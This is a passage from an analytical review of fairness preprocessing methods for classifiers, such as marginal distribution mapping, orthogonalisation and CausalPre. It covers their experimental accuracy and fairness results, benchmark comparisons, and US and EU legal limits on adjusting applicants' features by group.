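Plečko and Meinshausen describe this problem and offer two remedies. One is to process the outcomes as well as the features. The other is to train on the original data and process only the cases that need predictions. With the second remedy, the regression sets limits at half of income, gives hours no weight, and predicts an average limit of 22.5 for both groups. FLAP uses neither remedy, because it trains on processed features and unchanged decisions. An analyst who exempts a feature from FLAP's processing therefore risks turning it into a proxy.

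### Sorting features without a causal graph

Few people can draw a reliable causal graph for a table with dozens of columns. *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) requires the user only to sort the features into three classes. The sensitive attribute S may influence the outcome through admissible features but not through inadmissible ones, and features in the third class are unrelated to S. In hiring for manual labour, strength would be admissible, so an employer could hire more men because more men are strong, but could not prefer a man to an equally strong woman.

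CausalPre builds a new training set by drawing artificial records. It first estimates how the features, including S, occur together. The full set of features has too many combinations to estimate at once, so the method works with small, overlapping sets of strongly related features. It then separately estimates how the outcome depends on the permitted features that predict it best. In the new records, men and women have realistic strengths, but hiring depends only on permitted features. The employer does not need S for new applicants because the method does not change their data.

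On a census dataset with about 196,000 people and 28 attributes, Zheng and colleagues report that discrimination fell by 77 per cent with logistic regression, 69 per cent with random forests and 59 per cent with neural networks, while the AUC fell by less than 0.7 per cent. Their measure of discrimination compares the groups' odds of a favourable prediction among people with the same admissible features, so it excludes any difference that arises through those features. A lender that declared postal codes admissible could therefore score well on this measure while still using all the information about race that postal codes contain.

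CausalPre also has a partial-removal version, which mixes the original distribution with the fair one. On the two census datasets, even a removal strength of 0.99 could leave some discrimination. This is another reason to doubt that reducing removal strength slightly has only a small effect.

#### Features that fit neither list

Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, consider features whose admissibility is unclear. A postal code correlates with race, but it can also show that an applicant lives in a town whose only large factory is about to close. In other cases, a legitimate factor is missing from the data. Test scores depend heavily on family wealth, so a scholarship committee might call them inadmissible. But a high score from a poor student may be a sign of resilience, an unrecorded factor that helps predict academic success.

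Their method, LatentPre, prevents inadmissible features from influencing the outcome directly. It adds a hidden attribute that affects both the outcome and some of the inadmissible features, but is independent of S. To estimate this attribute, the method alternates between guessing each person's hidden value from the current estimates of how the attributes are related and using those guesses to update the estimates. A hidden attribute can be identified only if it has enough separate effects in the data, so the method splits the affected features into two sets that are as unrelated as possible given the other attributes.

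The researchers simulated unclear features by moving some useful ones to the inadmissible list at random, and missing factors by deleting some.

| Data | Discrimination, unclear features | AUC, unclear features | Discrimination, missing features | AUC, missing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −80% | −0.2% | −75% | −0.4% |
| COMPAS | −46% | −0.5% | −50% | −0.3% |
| Census-KDD | −77% | −4.2% | −83% | −2.6% |

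These results show that the method can recover useful information, but they don't show that the hidden attribute is resilience or the state of a local economy. The assumption that the hidden attribute is independent of S is also questionable. If poor applicants are more resilient on average than rich applicants, a hidden attribute with the same distribution in both groups cannot represent that difference.

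### Identical features, different processed values

Because both methods use each applicant's S at prediction time, two people with identical features can get different decisions. If the toy bank approves mapped incomes of 45 or more, it accepts an applicant from group 0 who earns 40 and refuses one from group 1 who earns the same. Raw-income cut-offs of 30 for group 0 and 60 for group 1 would give the same decisions. The mapping therefore applies a different standard to each group, as post-processing does, but at an earlier step where fewer people will notice.

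The refused applicant can object that she earns as much as the person the bank accepted and was refused only because of her group. The objection is strong when the feature means the same thing in both groups, as income does, because an income of 40 covers the same instalments in either group.

The same measurement can mean different things in different groups. The World Health Organization's usual threshold for anaemia is 130 grams of haemoglobin per litre of blood for men and 120 for women who are not pregnant. A reading of 125 indicates anaemia in a man but not in a woman, so a doctor who ignored sex would misdiagnose one of them. People who think an admission test understates the ability of students from bad schools make the same argument for adjusting its scores.

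This disagreement is partly factual, and outside evidence can help settle it. If students from group 0 later do better than students from group 1 who had the same raw score, the test scored them too low. If they do equally well, the test measured their preparation correctly, and an adjustment needs some other justification. Even a justified adjustment is crude, because it also raises the scores of students in group 0 who went to excellent schools. Ranking students within each school, as Texas does, addresses differences between schools more directly.

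In practice, some applicants will not want to state their group, and others will have a reason to lie. In the toy bank, someone from group 1 who earns 40 could double her processed income by claiming to belong to group 0. Processing only the training data avoids this problem but leaves the group differences in new applicants' features.

### What the law allows

From 1981, the US Employment Service applied the central step of marginal distribution mapping when it reported applicants' aptitude test scores as percentiles within their own racial or ethnic group. Congress banned this practice, known as race-norming, in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Under the Act, employers may not adjust scores on employment tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

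An employer that used either method on applicants' test scores, with race or sex as S, would violate the act. It is less clear how far the provision extends to features other than test scores, such as years of experience, but Title VII's general ban on treating applicants differently because of race or sex would apply to those too.

In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that New Haven had unlawfully treated firefighters on the basis of race when it discarded the results of promotion exams because no Black candidate would have qualified for immediate promotion. An employer can take such a step only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court did not object to employers considering how to make a test fair to all groups while they design it. That distinction seems to favour changing how an employer builds a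 classifier over changing individual applicants' scores, though the case did not concern software.

Federal policy has since made the exception in Ricci harder to use. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and the 2026 changes to employment guidance and credit regulation went further. Avoiding liability for unequal outcomes is a weaker justification for a race-conscious correction when that liability is less likely. Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII, so an employer can face legal risk whether or not it makes the correction.

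The law restricts lenders even more. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination against applicants based on race, sex and other characteristics. Its regulations generally stop lenders from asking about race or sex, with exceptions such as monitoring mortgage lending. A US bank would therefore often lack the data that both methods need, and would probably break the law if it used either method to adjust an applicant's features.

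In the European Union, the main obstacle is data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits the processing of data on race, ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless a specific exception applies. Sex and age are not on this list. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, created an exception in Article 10(5) for providers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing creditworthiness. These providers may process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and when other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

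These conditions suit a method that uses S only during training. They are harder to meet with orthogonalisation and marginal distribution mapping, because both need S for every new applicant, so the correction never ends. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

A legal right to process data about group membership does not include a right to treat people differently because of it. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums when statistics supported the difference.

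### Fair Mapping

Gambs and Ngueveu (2022), in *Fair mapping*, propose a method that does not need S at prediction time. A neural network moves people from disadvantaged groups onto the distribution of the privileged group, the one with the highest rate of favourable decisions. Training requires S, but the network's input consists only of the other features, so two applicants with identical features get identical processed values. Training balances four aims:

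- The network should leave the privileged group's records almost unchanged.
- A classifier that has learned to recognise groups in the original data should assign the other groups' transformed records to the privileged group.
- The transformed records should be close to the privileged group's records in earth mover's distance.
- Another network, which tries to guess people's groups from the transformed data, should fail.

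Because the processed data resemble a group that really exists, a lender can feed them to a classifier it already has, without retraining it.

The toy bank shows why doing without S is difficult. If group 1 is the privileged group, its incomes of 40, 60 and 80 should stay the same. The top earner in group 0 also has 40, so a network that doesn't use S must leave her income unchanged too. It can then match the two distributions only by changing group 0's incomes of 20 and 30 to 60 and 80, which makes the group's highest earner its lowest. Exact matches are rarer in real data with many features, but where the groups overlap, a method that doesn't use S cannot raise one person's values while leaving an identical person's unchanged.

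Gambs and Ngueveu tested how well other classifiers could guess people's groups after processing. The table shows these classifiers' balanced error rates, averaged over three splits of the data. Higher values mean better protection.

| Data and S | Raw data | Everyone processed | Privileged group left unprocessed | Pure guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census income, sex | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
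| German credit, age | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Artificial hiring data, sex | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| US census income, sex and race | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

On the census data with sex as S, the error rate in guessing sex nearly doubled to 0.26, still far from the 0.5 of random guessing. The repair of Feldman and colleagues did no better than the raw data. A lender that used the guesses with the 0.26 error rate as its decisions would produce a gap of 48 percentage points between the sexes, compared with 72 for the raw data.

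On three of the four datasets, leaving the privileged group's records unprocessed made group membership easier to identify than it was in the raw data, presumably because the network leaves recognisable traces in the records it processes. A lender therefore has to process everyone's records, including those that were supposed to stay the same.

The method was also unstable. The settings Gambs and Ngueveu selected for the census data gave an error rate of 0.33 in the initial search, but only 0.26 on new splits. The share of women's records that a classifier mistook for men's varied widely between splits, and the results were worst with four groups, some of which were small. On the artificial hiring data, classifiers trained on the processed records were also much less accurate.

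When existing classifiers were applied to the processed records, the gap between groups in favourable predictions shrank on every dataset except the one with four groups. But predictions for the disadvantaged group became less accurate, and its false positive rate rose. In lending, this would mean more loans to members of that group who then default. However, Gambs and Ngueveu measured errors against the original decisions, so some apparent errors may be corrections of unfair decisions.

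## What experiments show about accuracy and fairness

The loss of accuracy and the unfairness that remains under either method depend on the data and the classifier. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods most directly, using logistic regression on data about loan applications, US census incomes, re-arrests in Florida and simulated decisions. Most other experiments test only one of the methods, usually marginal distribution mapping.

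### The CF-metric and the CF-bound

To measure counterfactual fairness, one has to estimate what each person's features would have been in another group. The CF-metric does this by assuming that people would keep their rank on every feature. Let pᵢ(r) be the probability of approval that person i would then get in group r. For each pair of groups, the metric averages the change in probability over the N people in the test data, and its value is the largest of these averages:

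CF-metric = max over r, t of (1/N) Σᵢ |pᵢ(r) − pᵢ(t)|.

A value of 0.05 means that switching between the two groups that differ most would change people's chances by 5 percentage points on average.

The mapping has an advantage on this metric because both estimate counterfactual features in the same way. In the toy bank, the top earner in group 0 has an income of 40, and her estimated income in group 1 is 80. The mapping turns both incomes into 60, so her prediction stays the same. The same happens at every rank, so the metric is zero for any classifier. Orthogonalisation turns the 40 into 55 and the 80 into 65. If each extra unit of processed income adds 1 percentage point to the chance of approval, changing group shifts the chances of the top and bottom earners by 10 points and doesn't affect the middle earners, so the metric is 0.067.

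The metric would be zero for the mapping even if people would not keep their ranks in the other group. For example, the top earner in group 0 might have been the lowest earner in group 1, in which case her chance of approval would fall by 30 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the metric represents counterfactual fairness well only under the weak condition.

Chen and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the CF-bound, which relaxes the assumption about ranks. For each person, they find people in another group whose rank on every feature is within δ of hers, and compare her predicted probability with their average. They mostly set δ to 0.05, or five percentage points of rank. Suppose a woman has a 30 per cent chance of approval, and men with similar ranks have an average chance of 42 per cent. Her difference is 12 percentage points, and the CF-bound is the largest such difference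 for anyone in the data.

Because the bound is a maximum, one unusual person can determine it, and that person may have very few people to be compared with. If the features were continuous and unrelated to one another, about 10 per cent of the other group would be close enough to that person on any one feature, but only about one in 10,000 would be on four at once.

### Simulated decisions

In the simulations, Chen and colleagues compared the mapping with the 2019 method, which essentially uses orthogonalisation and shifts people's data by the difference between group averages. They ran each setting 100 times.

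The first simulation used the log-normal loan model and increased σ, the ratio of the groups' spreads in log income, from 1 to 2.8. The mapping's CF-metric stayed at zero throughout, while the averages-based method's never did. The zero is informative here because people in this simulation keep their ranks when their group changes.

The admissions example raised men's bonus from 0 to 80 points out of 100. At 80, four-fifths of the men have the top score, so they can't be ranked by score. No method achieved counterfactual fairness, but the mapping had the lowest CF-metric and CF-bound when the algorithm also averaged predictions over the groups. A third simulation had three racial groups and two features, income and years of education. When only the groups' incomes differed, the mapping achieved fairness and the averages-based method did not. When the groups' education differed, neither method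 did, though the mapping again came closest.

The fairness methods did not differ significantly in accuracy in any of the simulations. These results agree with the theory, but the simulations did not include the case where the mapping would do worst, in which a change of group would thoroughly reorder people.

### Loans, incomes and re-arrests

In the tests on real data, Chen and colleagues also applied orthogonalisation itself. They trained on all but 10,000 of the smartphone lender's 203,656 applications. For Adult, the US census data, they trained on 32,561 people and tested on 16,281. For COMPAS, they trained on 5,090 defendants and tested on 1,697. In both Adult and COMPAS, S combined sex and race.

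The table shows classifiers trained on the processed features alone. Lower values of the two fairness measures are better.

| Data | Measure | S included | S deleted | Orthogonalisation | Marginal distribution mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Accuracy (%) | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.4 | 87.4 |
| | CF-metric | 0.0392 | 0.0130 | 0.0011 | 0.0007 |
| | CF-bound | 0.164 | 0.140 | 0.133 | 0.123 |
| Adult | Accuracy (%) | 76.1 | 76.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
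| | CF-metric | 0.2779 | 0.2338 | 0.0228 | 0.0022 |
| | CF-bound | 0.915 | 0.842 | 0.715 | 0.747 |
| COMPAS | Accuracy (%) | 57.4 | 57.3 | 56.0 | 56.1 |
| | CF-metric | 0.2274 | 0.1406 | 0.0054 | 0.0027 |
| | CF-bound | 0.609 | 0.589 | 0.485 | 0.401 |

Both methods reduce the CF-metric to a tenth or less of its value when S is only deleted. The mapping gives the lowest CF-metric on every dataset, as expected from how the metric works. On the CF-bound, the mapping does better on loans and COMPAS, and orthogonalisation does better on Adult.

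The bounds fall much less than the metrics. On Adult, even with the better method, at least one person's chance differs by 72 percentage points from the average for similarly ranked people in another group. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because these data satisfy neither the strong nor the weak condition. Another possible reason is that many of Adult's features are categories, such as occupation and marital status, for which ranks mean little.

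The choice of δ also affects which method looks fairer:

| Data | Method | δ = 0 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Orthogonalisation | 0.098 | 0.123 | 0.133 | 0.147 | 0.236 |
| | Mapping | 0.051 | 0.107 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.235 |
| Adult | Orthogonalisation | 0.872 | 0.681 | 0.715 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| | Mapping | 0.521 | 0.647 | 0.747 | 0.759 | 0.798 |
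| COMPAS | Orthogonalisation | 0.459 | 0.442 | 0.485 | 0.535 | 0.543 |
| | Mapping | 0.776 | 0.384 | 0.401 | 0.447 | 0.562 |

Chen and colleagues describe the results for different values of δ as mostly consistent. They are consistent on the loans, but on Adult the mapping does better at 0 and 0.025 and worse from 0.05 upwards, and on COMPAS it does better at the three middle values and worse at both ends. The mapping ought to have its greatest advantage at δ = 0, which requires identical ranks. Its poor result there on COMPAS may come from averaging over very few people. At δ = 1, where the bound compares each person with the whole of another group, deleting S gives a lower bound on the loans (0.211) than either method.

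In the paper on Orthogonal to Bias, Chen and Zhu report accuracies and counterfactual metrics for COMPAS that match those of Chen and colleagues after rounding, so they probably took the figures from the earlier paper instead of testing the two methods again on these data. For the mapping on Adult, they give a metric of 0.0228 instead of 0.0022. This looks like a copying error, and it makes the mapping appear ten times less fair than in the original experiment.

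### Why the accuracies are so low

About 76 per cent of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a program that always predicted a low income would be as accurate as any of these models. But FLAP draws each prediction at random with the calculated probability instead of using a cut-off. If a model correctly gives some people a 90 per cent chance of a high income, a cut-off at one half would be right for about 90 per cent of them, while random draws would be right for only about 82 per cent (0.9² + 0.1²).

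Random draws based only on the overall rate, ignoring the features, would match 64 per cent of the outcomes in Adult. The models matched 76 per cent, so they learned something. On COMPAS, where the two outcomes are roughly equally common, random draws would match about half, and the models matched 56 or 57 per cent. Johndrow and Lum's random forests, which used a cut-off, reached 65 to 72 per cent on similar data.

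The loan models may have learned very little. An applicant with average features had a 90 to 95 per cent predicted chance of approval, depending on the group. If the lender approved 93 per cent of all applicants, a model that ignored the features and approved each applicant at random with a 93 per cent chance would match 87 per cent of the lender's decisions, about as many as every model in the table. In that case, processing the features could hardly have reduced accuracy.

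For these reasons, the small accuracy losses in the table are a poor guide to what a lender with a fixed cut-off would lose. The largest loss, 1.45 percentage points on COMPAS, means that about 25 fewer of the 1,697 defendants in the test data were classified correctly.

### What the repair cost on two datasets

Feldman and colleagues measured how much accuracy classifiers that use a cut-off lost under their median version of the mapping. They repaired each dataset at strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. S was sex in the US census income data and whether an applicant was over 25 in the German credit data. They also used the exam results of the 118 firefighters in Ricci v. DeStefano, with race as S and a pass mark of 70 as the classifier.

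The experiments measure usefulness as one minus the balanced error rate for the outcome Y. This is the average of the accuracy for people with a favourable outcome and the accuracy for people with an unfavourable outcome. Guessing scores 50 per cent even when one outcome is much more common, so the measure is stricter than ordinary accuracy.

Before repair, all three datasets gave disparate impact ratios below 0.8, and repair raised all three ratios above 0.8. With a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates outcomes with a flat boundary, full repair reduced usefulness on the census data only from about 74 to 72 per cent. On German credit, usefulness fell from about 72 to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Some partial repairs pushed the ratio above 1, so the classifier favoured the previously disadvantaged group. The combinatorial and geometric versions of repair gave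 similar results.

Feldman and colleagues suspect the collapse on German credit has to do with the outcomes in that dataset, and note that rival methods lose accuracy there too. But removing information about age should not have such a large effect. The repair keeps each applicant's rank within their age group, so a classifier should still distinguish good risks from bad ones within each group. About a fifth of the applicants are in the younger group, and 70 per cent of all applicants are good risks. With those proportions, age group alone could produce a usefulness of 72 per cent only if the groups' shares of good risks differed by about 60 percentage points. On the same data, Kamiran and Calders found a gap of only 11 points in the predictions of a classifier that used S.

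The procedure itself may therefore have destroyed useful information. The dataset has only 1,000 people, the repair divides them into coarse buckets based on the smaller group, and features with many tied values do not map cleanly. A lender with a small dataset could have the same problem, regardless of the size of the group difference it wanted to remove.

Feldman and colleagues also report that, for any level of fairness, some version of their repair was more accurate than three earlier methods on these two datasets. Part of this advantage existed before any repair. They had set their classifiers to give both outcomes equal weight, and even on the original data their logistic regression was much fairer and more accurate than the logistic regression in the study from which they took the earlier methods' results.

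### Orthogonalisation with different classifiers

He and colleagues first tested orthogonalisation on artificial data with two groups and two continuous features. Before processing, one group made up 76.2 per cent of the people with one predicted outcome and 36.5 per cent of those with the other. After full removal, the shares were 62.7 and 52.9 per cent, so the difference shrank from about 40 percentage points to about 10. The accuracy of logistic regression fell from 87.0 to 81.1 per cent. Some remaining difference is expected because matching the groups' averages does not equalise the shares above a cut-off.

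They then tested five kinds of classifier on the German credit, COMPAS and Adult datasets, and compared the results with those of three earlier fairness methods. They conclude that orthogonalised features gave higher accuracy for the same degree of fairness. One reason is that the user can choose among classifiers, whereas each earlier method comes with its own classifier.

On average, the processed features had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the originals. S explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in a typical feature, so the processing changed most people's values very little. Many small differences can together make it possible to guess someone's group well, but removing them leaves most of the other information in place.

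He and colleagues tested whether the predictions contained information about S by training a random forest and a neural network to guess each person's group from the predicted probability alone. They reported the better of the two results. The table shows the results on the Adult dataset, with age group as S.

| Classifier trained on orthogonalised features | Accuracy in predicting income (%) | Accuracy in guessing age group from the prediction (%) |
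|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the more common answer) | 75 | 67 |
| Logistic regression | 84 | 67 |
| AdaBoost (many simple classifiers combined) | 84 | 67 |
| Neural network | 85 | 67 |
| Random forest | 85 | 72 |
| Support vector machine with curved boundaries | 85 | 73 |

The predictions of the random forest and the support vector machine still contained some information about age, even though no processed feature correlated with it. A single predicted probability contains much less information than the full set of features, from which some tabular foundation models can recover the sensitive attribute S perfectly.

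The 67 per cent for the other classifiers does not prove that their predictions contain no information about age. Suppose that two-thirds of people are in the older group, and that the chance of being in it is 60 per cent for people with a low predicted income and 75 per cent for those with a high one. The best guess is "older" in both cases, so guesses are still right 67 per cent of the time even though the predictions depend on age. He and colleagues explain this weakness, which a balanced error rate would avoid.

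On German credit, the five classifiers reached 74 or 75 per cent accuracy, but always predicting a good credit risk would have been right 71 per cent of the time. The collapse that Feldman and colleagues found on the same dataset would hardly affect accuracy, because a classifier that approved everyone would lose only about 4 percentage points.

### Benchmarks of several methods

Researchers who develop a method choose the datasets, competing methods and settings used to test it, so comparisons by others are useful. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) compared the repair with three methods that modify the learning algorithm. Three of the paper's six authors had also worked on the repair, so the comparison is not fully independent.

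The experiments used five datasets: Adult, German credit, the firefighters' exam, and two versions of COMPAS, one for any re-arrest and one for violent crime. They combined the data repair with four classifiers (a support vector machine, a decision tree, naive Bayes and logistic regression) and ran every test on ten random splits of each dataset into training and test data. No method was both the fairest and the most accurate on all datasets. The same method could also look much fairer on one split than on another, so a lender that compared several methods on a single split might choose one largely by chance.

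When they merged several racial categories into white and non-white before the repair, the support vector machines became consistently more accurate. They suggest that the repair preserves more information when each group has more members. Merging made little difference to measured fairness, but it can hide differences among the combined groups.

Friedler and colleagues also compared fairness measures with one another. Measures that compare groups' error rates rose and fell together, and they tended to improve with accuracy. Measures that compare rates of favourable predictions formed a separate cluster. So the trade-off between fairness and accuracy mainly concerns demographic parity, which the repair aims for.

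*Fairness-Aware Learning with Prejudice Free Representations* (2020) later used the same software to promote a different method. With race as S, the new method achieved a better disparate impact ratio than every rival except the repair, at comparable accuracy. This supports the repair more strongly than its developers' own results do, because the researchers had reason to favour their own method.

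Rankings like this may change when the data is prepared differently. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) reran the algorithms from Friedler and colleagues' benchmark on bank data prepared in different ways. The results varied widely, especially the fairness measures.

*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) is the largest survey of outcomes, covering 17 methods, eight prediction tasks and four fairness measures. Fairness improved in 46 per cent of cases, while both fairness and predictive performance got worse in 25 per cent. Performance fell in 42 to 66 per cent of cases, depending on which of 11 performance measures was used. No method gave the best trade-off between fairness and performance in every case. Because these figures pool many kinds of method, they can't be used to work out how often mapping or orthogonalisation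 fails, but they are a reason to test any such method before relying on it.

Orthogonalisation rarely appears in these benchmarks. Friedler and colleagues did not test it, and neither did Oldfield and colleagues, who published classifier results only for reweighing. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) describes a much larger test of seven methods on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, with five random splits of each. The seven methods include the repair but not orthogonalisation.

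#### Credit scoring and profit

Accuracy weights all errors equally, although some cost a lender more than others. Suppose a loan earns 10 if the customer repays and loses 60 if the customer defaults. Six errors cost the lender 60 if they are refusals of people who would have repaid, but 360 if they are approvals of people who default.

*Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) compared eight fairness methods by profit as well as predictive performance. It used seven credit datasets of 1,000 to 307,511 applicants, with age group as the sensitive attribute. Two of the methods, reweighing and the repair method of Feldman and colleagues, preprocessed the data. The other six acted during or after training.

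They conclude that methods that act during training balance profit and fairness well, and that a lender can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at relatively low cost. They also find that a model can approximately satisfy several fairness measures at once.

Kozodoi and colleagues prefer equalised odds to demographic parity for lending. If the groups differ in their ability to repay, equal approval rates can mean more defaults in the poorer group, and a default can harm a customer more than a refusal. Judging by equalised odds puts the repair at a disadvantage, because all nine preprocessing methods that Kozodoi and colleagues catalogue aim for demographic parity instead.

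One of their datasets had 3,123 applicants, of whom 12 per cent, or about 375 people, belonged to the sensitive age group. Ranks within a group that small are imprecise, especially in the tails, where many lending decisions fall.

#### Processing for one prediction task

In *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) argue that methods such as the mapping remove more information than necessary. They measure dependence with the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi correlation, which is the highest correlation that any function of the features can have with any function of S. It is zero only if the features are jointly independent of S. A prediction is a function of the features, so its dependence on S can never exceed theirs and may be much lower.

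For example, suppose everyone in group 1 has 10 more in income and 10 less in savings than the person of the same rank in group 0. The sum of income and savings is then the same in both groups, so a lender that uses this sum as its score has nothing to correct. Both orthogonalisation and the mapping would change the two features anyway.

Sohn and colleagues instead train a neural network to alter the data so that a model trained on the result makes predictions that depend less on S. The network can also alter the outcomes in the training data. They compare this with the repair and with the barycentre version of the mapping on an artificial regression problem. The single feature X follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and its average is 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. Apart from a little noise, the outcome is

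−sin(X) in group 0 and sin(X) + 2X in group 1.

The groups' features differ only by a constant, so orthogonalisation would give the same processed values as the mapping, and the test applies to both. The problem is very hard for either method. A person in group 0 with X = 1 and a person in group 1 with X = 2 both get a processed value of 1.5, but their outcomes are about −0.8 and 4.9. A model without S can do no better than predict the average, about 2, for both people. Sohn and colleagues' method balanced error and fairness better with all three regression models they tried. Few real features are related to the outcome in such opposite ways in two groups, so the advantage may not be as large on real data.

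Sohn and colleagues ran their main experiments on Adult and two other census tasks, with five kinds of classifier. They did not test marginal distribution mapping or orthogonalisation in these experiments. Their new method generally did slightly better than reweighing and three other rival methods. Methods that act during training did slightly better still, which agrees with the result of Kozodoi and colleagues. Sohn and colleagues point out that preprocessing is still useful when an organisation cannot change the training procedure or passes its data to others.

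Data tailored to one outcome may also be unfair when used for another. A bank that alters its data for predicting defaults has no guarantee of fairness if it later uses the same data to set credit limits. If the processed features were jointly independent of S, demographic parity would be guaranteed for both uses.

### When lower accuracy is an improvement

Nearly all of these experiments measure accuracy against the recorded outcomes. If those outcomes are biased, a fairer classifier's predictions should differ from them. As Feldman and colleagues point out, lower accuracy may be desirable if the original accuracy came from past discrimination.

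However, a fall in accuracy can also mean that the predictions have got worse. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, of whom 60 are qualified. In the past, officers approved all 60 qualified applicants in group 1 but only 40 of the 60 in group 0. Two classifiers each approve 60 people from each group and make no mistakes in group 1. In group 0, classifier A approves the 60 who are qualified, while classifier B approves the 40 whom the officers approved and 20 who are not qualified.

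| | Agreement with the officers' decisions | Correct by actual qualification |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the officers' decisions | 100% | 90% |
| Classifier A | 90% | 100% |
| Classifier B | 90% | 80% |

The two classifiers have the same measured accuracy and the same approval rates, but one corrects every past mistake and the other adds 20 new ones. An analyst who has only the officers' decisions cannot tell them apart.

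Biased outcomes also distort equalised odds. Classifier A makes no errors, but it approves 20 of the 60 people in group 0 who are recorded as refused. Its recorded false positive rate is therefore 33 per cent in group 0 and zero in group 1.

The importance of a loss of accuracy depends on what the outcome records. In the loan data of Chen and colleagues, the outcome is the lender's own decision, so accuracy measures only how well a model imitates the lender. They add that a fair model may come closer to the original decisions by chance, because the lender had information that the researchers did not. In the firefighters' data, the outcome is whether a candidate passed an exam that may not measure ability well. In COMPAS, the outcome is re-arrest, which depends partly on policing.

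The Adult dataset records whether people earned more than $50,000, so a classifier that loses accuracy on it is worse at predicting real incomes, although those incomes may reflect discrimination by employers. Loan repayment is also a fact rather than an opinion, but a lender observes it only for people it lent to. If past loan officers approved only the strongest applicants in one group, the records contain little evidence about whether the rest of that group would have repaid.

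Simulations can avoid this problem, because a researcher can generate correct decisions, add a known bias, train a classifier on the biased decisions and score its predictions against the correct ones. Chen and colleagues could have done this, since they set the size of the direct effect of race themselves, but they compared predictions with the biased decisions.

### Evidence from systems in use

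None of these experiments followed people after an organisation had used either method to decide their applications. Chen and colleagues tested their models on a real lender's past applications, and the lender's decisions did not change. In 2018 Friedler and colleagues wrote that they had not yet seen extensive use of fairness algorithms in hiring, sentencing or lending, and thought the main obstacle was the difficulty of comparing methods.

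The closest precedent is the US Employment Service's race-norming of aptitude tests. That practice adjusted only one set of scores, so it provides no evidence about a classifier trained on many processed features.

Stored data also cannot show how many applicants would misstate their group or how fast the groups' distributions would drift. A lender that approves different people will also later train on different repayment records. Measuring these effects would require a trial in which the lender processes the features for only some applicants, then follows all of them for the length of their loans.
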